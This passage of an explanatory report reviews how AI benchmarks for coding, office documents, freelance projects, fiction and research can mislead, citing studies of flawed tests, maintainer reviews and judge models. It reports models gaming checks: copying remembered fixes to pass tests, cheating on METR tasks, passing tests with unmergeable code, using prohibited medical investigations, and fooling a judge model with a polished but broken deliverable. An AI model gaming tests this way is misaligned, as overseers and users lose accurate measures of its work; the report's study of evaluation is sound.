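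In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company explained why it had stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark. The best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4% of them, the engineers found faults that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible:

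- The tests demanded a detail that the description never mentioned (35.5%). One set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.
- The tests covered more than the description did (18.8%). One description mentioned a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The problem had some other fault (5.1%).

These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If all the others are sound, a model that solves them and fails the 82 faulty ones will score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the limit.

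Some models solved problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of the original fixes, which were evidently in their training data.

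OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. These would make up about an eighth of its successes even if it passed every sound task.

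Tests that check too little could explain some of those successes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Some models may also have succeeded by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. In September 2026, Scale Labs released a second version of the benchmark that it describes as cleaner and harder to game.

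Model developers relied on these two benchmarks for months before anyone found out how many of their tasks were faulty.

### Code that maintainers would accept

Code can pass fair tests and still be rejected by a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they would have accepted only about 68% of the human-written ones.

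METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. After the adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some only ignored the project's style, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

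Maintainers ignored the absence of new tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, which was a disadvantage because human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. The data are too uncertain to show that the gap is widening. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

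An earlier METR comparison, from August 2025, used 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR's staff judged none of those solutions ready to merge.

The later study also contains evidence that untested qualities can improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many code changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5, released between those two models, wrote noticeably worse code by the maintainers' standards. The companies had access to similar tests, so the difference probably comes from their other training data, their rewards or their priorities.

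Cheating makes a pass even harder to interpret. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR got three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, and it didn't consider them robust. Suppose, for example, that a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

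Models have clearly become better at making tests pass, and there is some evidence that their code has become tidier. None of these studies followed the code long enough to show whether colleagues could maintain it a year later, which is what matters most to many companies.

### Documents compared with professionals' own

No program can decide whether a sales forecast or an insurance report is good, so OpenAI's researchers asked people in the relevant jobs to judge it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. An expert takes about seven hours to complete a task, on average. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment company prepares a quotation from a price list. In another, a supervisor turns two investigators'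 notes into a report on an insurance claim.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's. They weren't told which was which, though some could have guessed because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

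Such rapid progress on work with no exact check is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that nobody can measure or train such quality. But the measurement is noisy. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If random guessing would produce 50% agreement, the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the experts' improvement over chance. It was less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model itself.

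A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Other experts therefore rated a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's version was better. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so at most 61% were losses, and up to about 1.8% of all its work may have been catastrophic. If the charity's pages were as risky, about 180 patients a month could receive a dangerous one.

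Some of the faults were easy to remove. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. After the researchers told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and the PowerPoint figure fell to 64%. Experts also preferred its work more often, by five percentage points. The model could already inspect its pages but had done so only 15% of the time, so some of the poor quality came from not checking.

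Models also make mistakes when the request is vague. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. Scale Labs found a similar weakness in coding agents, which had learned to ask good questions but not when to ask them. Patients rarely supply full instructions, so GDPval scores probably overestimate how well a model would serve them.

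The time needed for checking also limits the practical benefit. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert. But if the expert reviewed each attempt and redid the work whenever the attempt wasn't judged better than an expert's work, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. This calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

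### Projects that a client would accept

Models look much less capable when the work is a complete freelance project. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours to complete, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

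The researchers first tried to write a rubric for each project but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. Instead, three evaluators judged the work as a whole, deciding by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators described 46% of the work as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, and some work was both. The incomplete work included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

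Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but most of this agreement could be chance, because nearly all the work was bad. If two evaluators each accepted a random 3% of the work, they would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), so we can't tell from this figure how reliably people recognise the rare successes. The researchers also audited every success before calculating how much money the systems would have saved, which is a more useful safeguard.

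The scores have since risen quickly. Import AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the same model, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from a better setup. Each model now has up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a critic model that inspects its work and prompts it to revise. The critic improved results even though it has no answer key.

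The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a judge model. It set the judge's pass mark using four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models:

| Systems judged | Work that people accepted | Work that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. A client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a misshapen 3D model with no surface detail. To notice the 3D model's flaws, a judge has to open the file in the right program and look around, which current AI models do badly.

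The judge still ranked the systems almost correctly, so a developer could use it to check whether a new version was an improvement, but a client could not use it to find out how often the work would be good enough. The charity had to allow for the same change in error rates after training its model, but the models graded here were newer and had not been trained against the judge.

### Why the document and project scores differ

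In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Experts judged both by comparing the model's work with a professional's. Neither set of tasks has an exact check, so the lack of one can't explain most of the gap between the scores.

The difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably has more to do with the kind of output than with task length. GDPval tasks mostly involve research, writing and office files, while most Remote Labor Index projects produce visual or audio work, which models are generally weaker at. Win rates fell on longer GDPval tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index the newest models did at least as well on projects that had taken people longer. A model can write code in a few minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

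Models don't always do good work even when the outcome can be checked. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of them but had an average score of 77.4%, so it often did much of a task without finishing it. A company can use a check to reject the unfinished work, but that doesn't make the model able to finish it.

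APEX-Agents, a third benchmark of office work, uses tasks from banking, consulting and law that take an expert about two hours, much less than GDPval's. A judge model marks each answer against a rubric of fairly objective facts, yet the best score was only 30% in February 2026. Brand and Burnham explain that the task writers used models to make the tasks harder and filled the computer's folders with irrelevant documents. Here too, the messiness of the work and the choice of tasks can affect a score as much as whether there is a way to check the answers.

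### Prose after training on an author's books

Experts dislike most of the fiction that models write when simply asked to. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether training the models differently would change their opinion. Three models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers from graduate writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

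When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed:

| What the experts compared | Odds ratio for the model with a prompt | Odds ratio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

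An odds ratio above 1 means that experts favoured the model's text over the human's. Fine-tuning removed many of the features that mark prose as a model's, such as frequent clichés. The best AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model.

This is strong evidence that a model's prose can improve without an exact check or a grader. The model only had to predict the next word of good books. The researchers didn't need to define the writers' taste, because the text already reflected it.

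This result covers only 450-word imitations of known authors, which are easier than inventing a style or sustaining a plot. The model competed against trained imitators, not the authors themselves, and its writing improved far more in faithfulness to style than in quality. Success with one kind of prose also doesn't guarantee success with another. Meta's rubric-trained model, for example, wrote poor Wikipedia articles.

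### Why models' prose can be hard to follow

Many readers complain that recent models write dense, awkward sentences. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, and counted features such as:

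- three or more nouns in a row, as in "reader-patience budget"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as when a conversation "eats" something
- clauses that leave out an optional "that"
- words that belong together but stand far apart

All nine frontier models used inanimate subjects of this kind and rare word combinations more often than human writers did. Most also strung more nouns together and put related words farther apart.

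To separate the wording from the content, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back. The translated sentences had about the same meaning but generally fewer of these features, which suggests that the models had chosen difficult wording when easier wording was available. Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, so it would simplify some human writing too. But the reduction was small for older or less heavily trained models. In the Olmo family of models, it was larger for the version trained on instructions than for the base model, and larger still for the version trained to reason.

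Clark and colleagues suspect that training with exact checks is partly responsible. Such training rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow the explanation, and limits on length reward the model for fitting more into fewer words. They tested this by training a small model to turn records of events into English sentences. Each record had two correct versions, one usually shorter than the other, and the reward included a penalty for length.

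With no length penalty and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, separate runs ended up choosing the short version, without "that", anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. With any length penalty, every run ended up choosing it almost every time. People vary their choice with the context and are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict. The model's preference for the short version spread to two phrases it had not been trained on, "sure that" and "so that". It spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the drift penalty.

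The experiment shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of compression, but not that one did so in ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers haven't published their full rewards. If the suspicion is right, training with exact checks for correct answers may make the writing worse, rather than just fail to improve it. Preference training, by contrast, tends to make answers too long. If both kinds of training have affected a model, a patient could receive a page from it that is both too long and too dense.

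The study did not test the texts on readers, so its measures of difficulty are proxies. A page could avoid every feature on the list and still confuse a patient. The study also compared models' essays and chats with student essays and film subtitles, which are imperfect matches. Within those limits, the newest Claude model, Opus 5.5, scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, and for eight of these the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. Developers can apparently reduce the problem, whatever its cause.

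### Good answers that are all alike

A page can be good when read alone but tiresome among a thousand similar pages. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, examined this problem using 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. In one test, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver.

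Comparing time to a river is a good answer, and the repetition shows only when someone looks at the whole set of answers. The models came from different companies, so a user who switches models to get a new idea may well get the same one.

Best-of-*n* also helps less when the drafts are similar. Eight independent drafts gave the charity a 94% chance of at least one excellent page, but if the eight are minor variations on two drafts, the chance is only 51% (1 − 0.7²).

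Jiang and colleagues also collected ratings from 25 people for each of many answers. Judge models and reward models matched these ratings less well when people disagreed about which of several good answers they preferred.

How much it matters that a model's answers are similar depends on their purpose. Patients who ask about warfarin should all get the same warning, and someone who reads one page won't notice that 9,999 others open the same way. Variety is much more valuable in fiction and in research, where many people working on the same idea will miss other ideas. Checking each answer separately can't produce variety. Developers can measure how similar a set of answers is and reward differences, but random nonsense is also varied, so they would still need some way to judge whether each answer is good.

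### Research that its authors rejected

Research combines parts that a program can check with parts that only experts can judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

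In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described a more successful case, in which automated researchers did well on failures they could measure. The two studies fit the idea that automated researchers do better when they have a usable way to check their work. An agent that can measure a failure can try many remedies and keep the best, but it has no comparable score for whether a question is interesting or an explanation convincing.

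Two rejected papers are very little evidence, however. An agent whose work was good enough half the time would still fail both attempts in a quarter of such studies. At 95% confidence, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The original authors knew their subject very well, but they may have preferred their own approach. An agent that usually fails could still be useful if experts could recognise its successes quickly.

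Experts also preferred the research plans of Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained model, although such plans can't be checked exactly. Writing a promising plan may require different skills from finishing a convincing study. Scale Labs tested three coding agents on 66 tasks in early drug discovery. The agents had enough scientific knowledge, but all three struggled with long tasks that required high-level planning.

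A program that can check a conclusion may still miss poor reasoning. Scale Labs also tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed, and for some systems up to a fifth of the correct verdicts came from investigations that the case writers had prohibited. A program that only compared verdicts with the answer key would have accepted these. A scientist building on the work, or a doctor treating the next patient the same way, would need to know how the system reached them.
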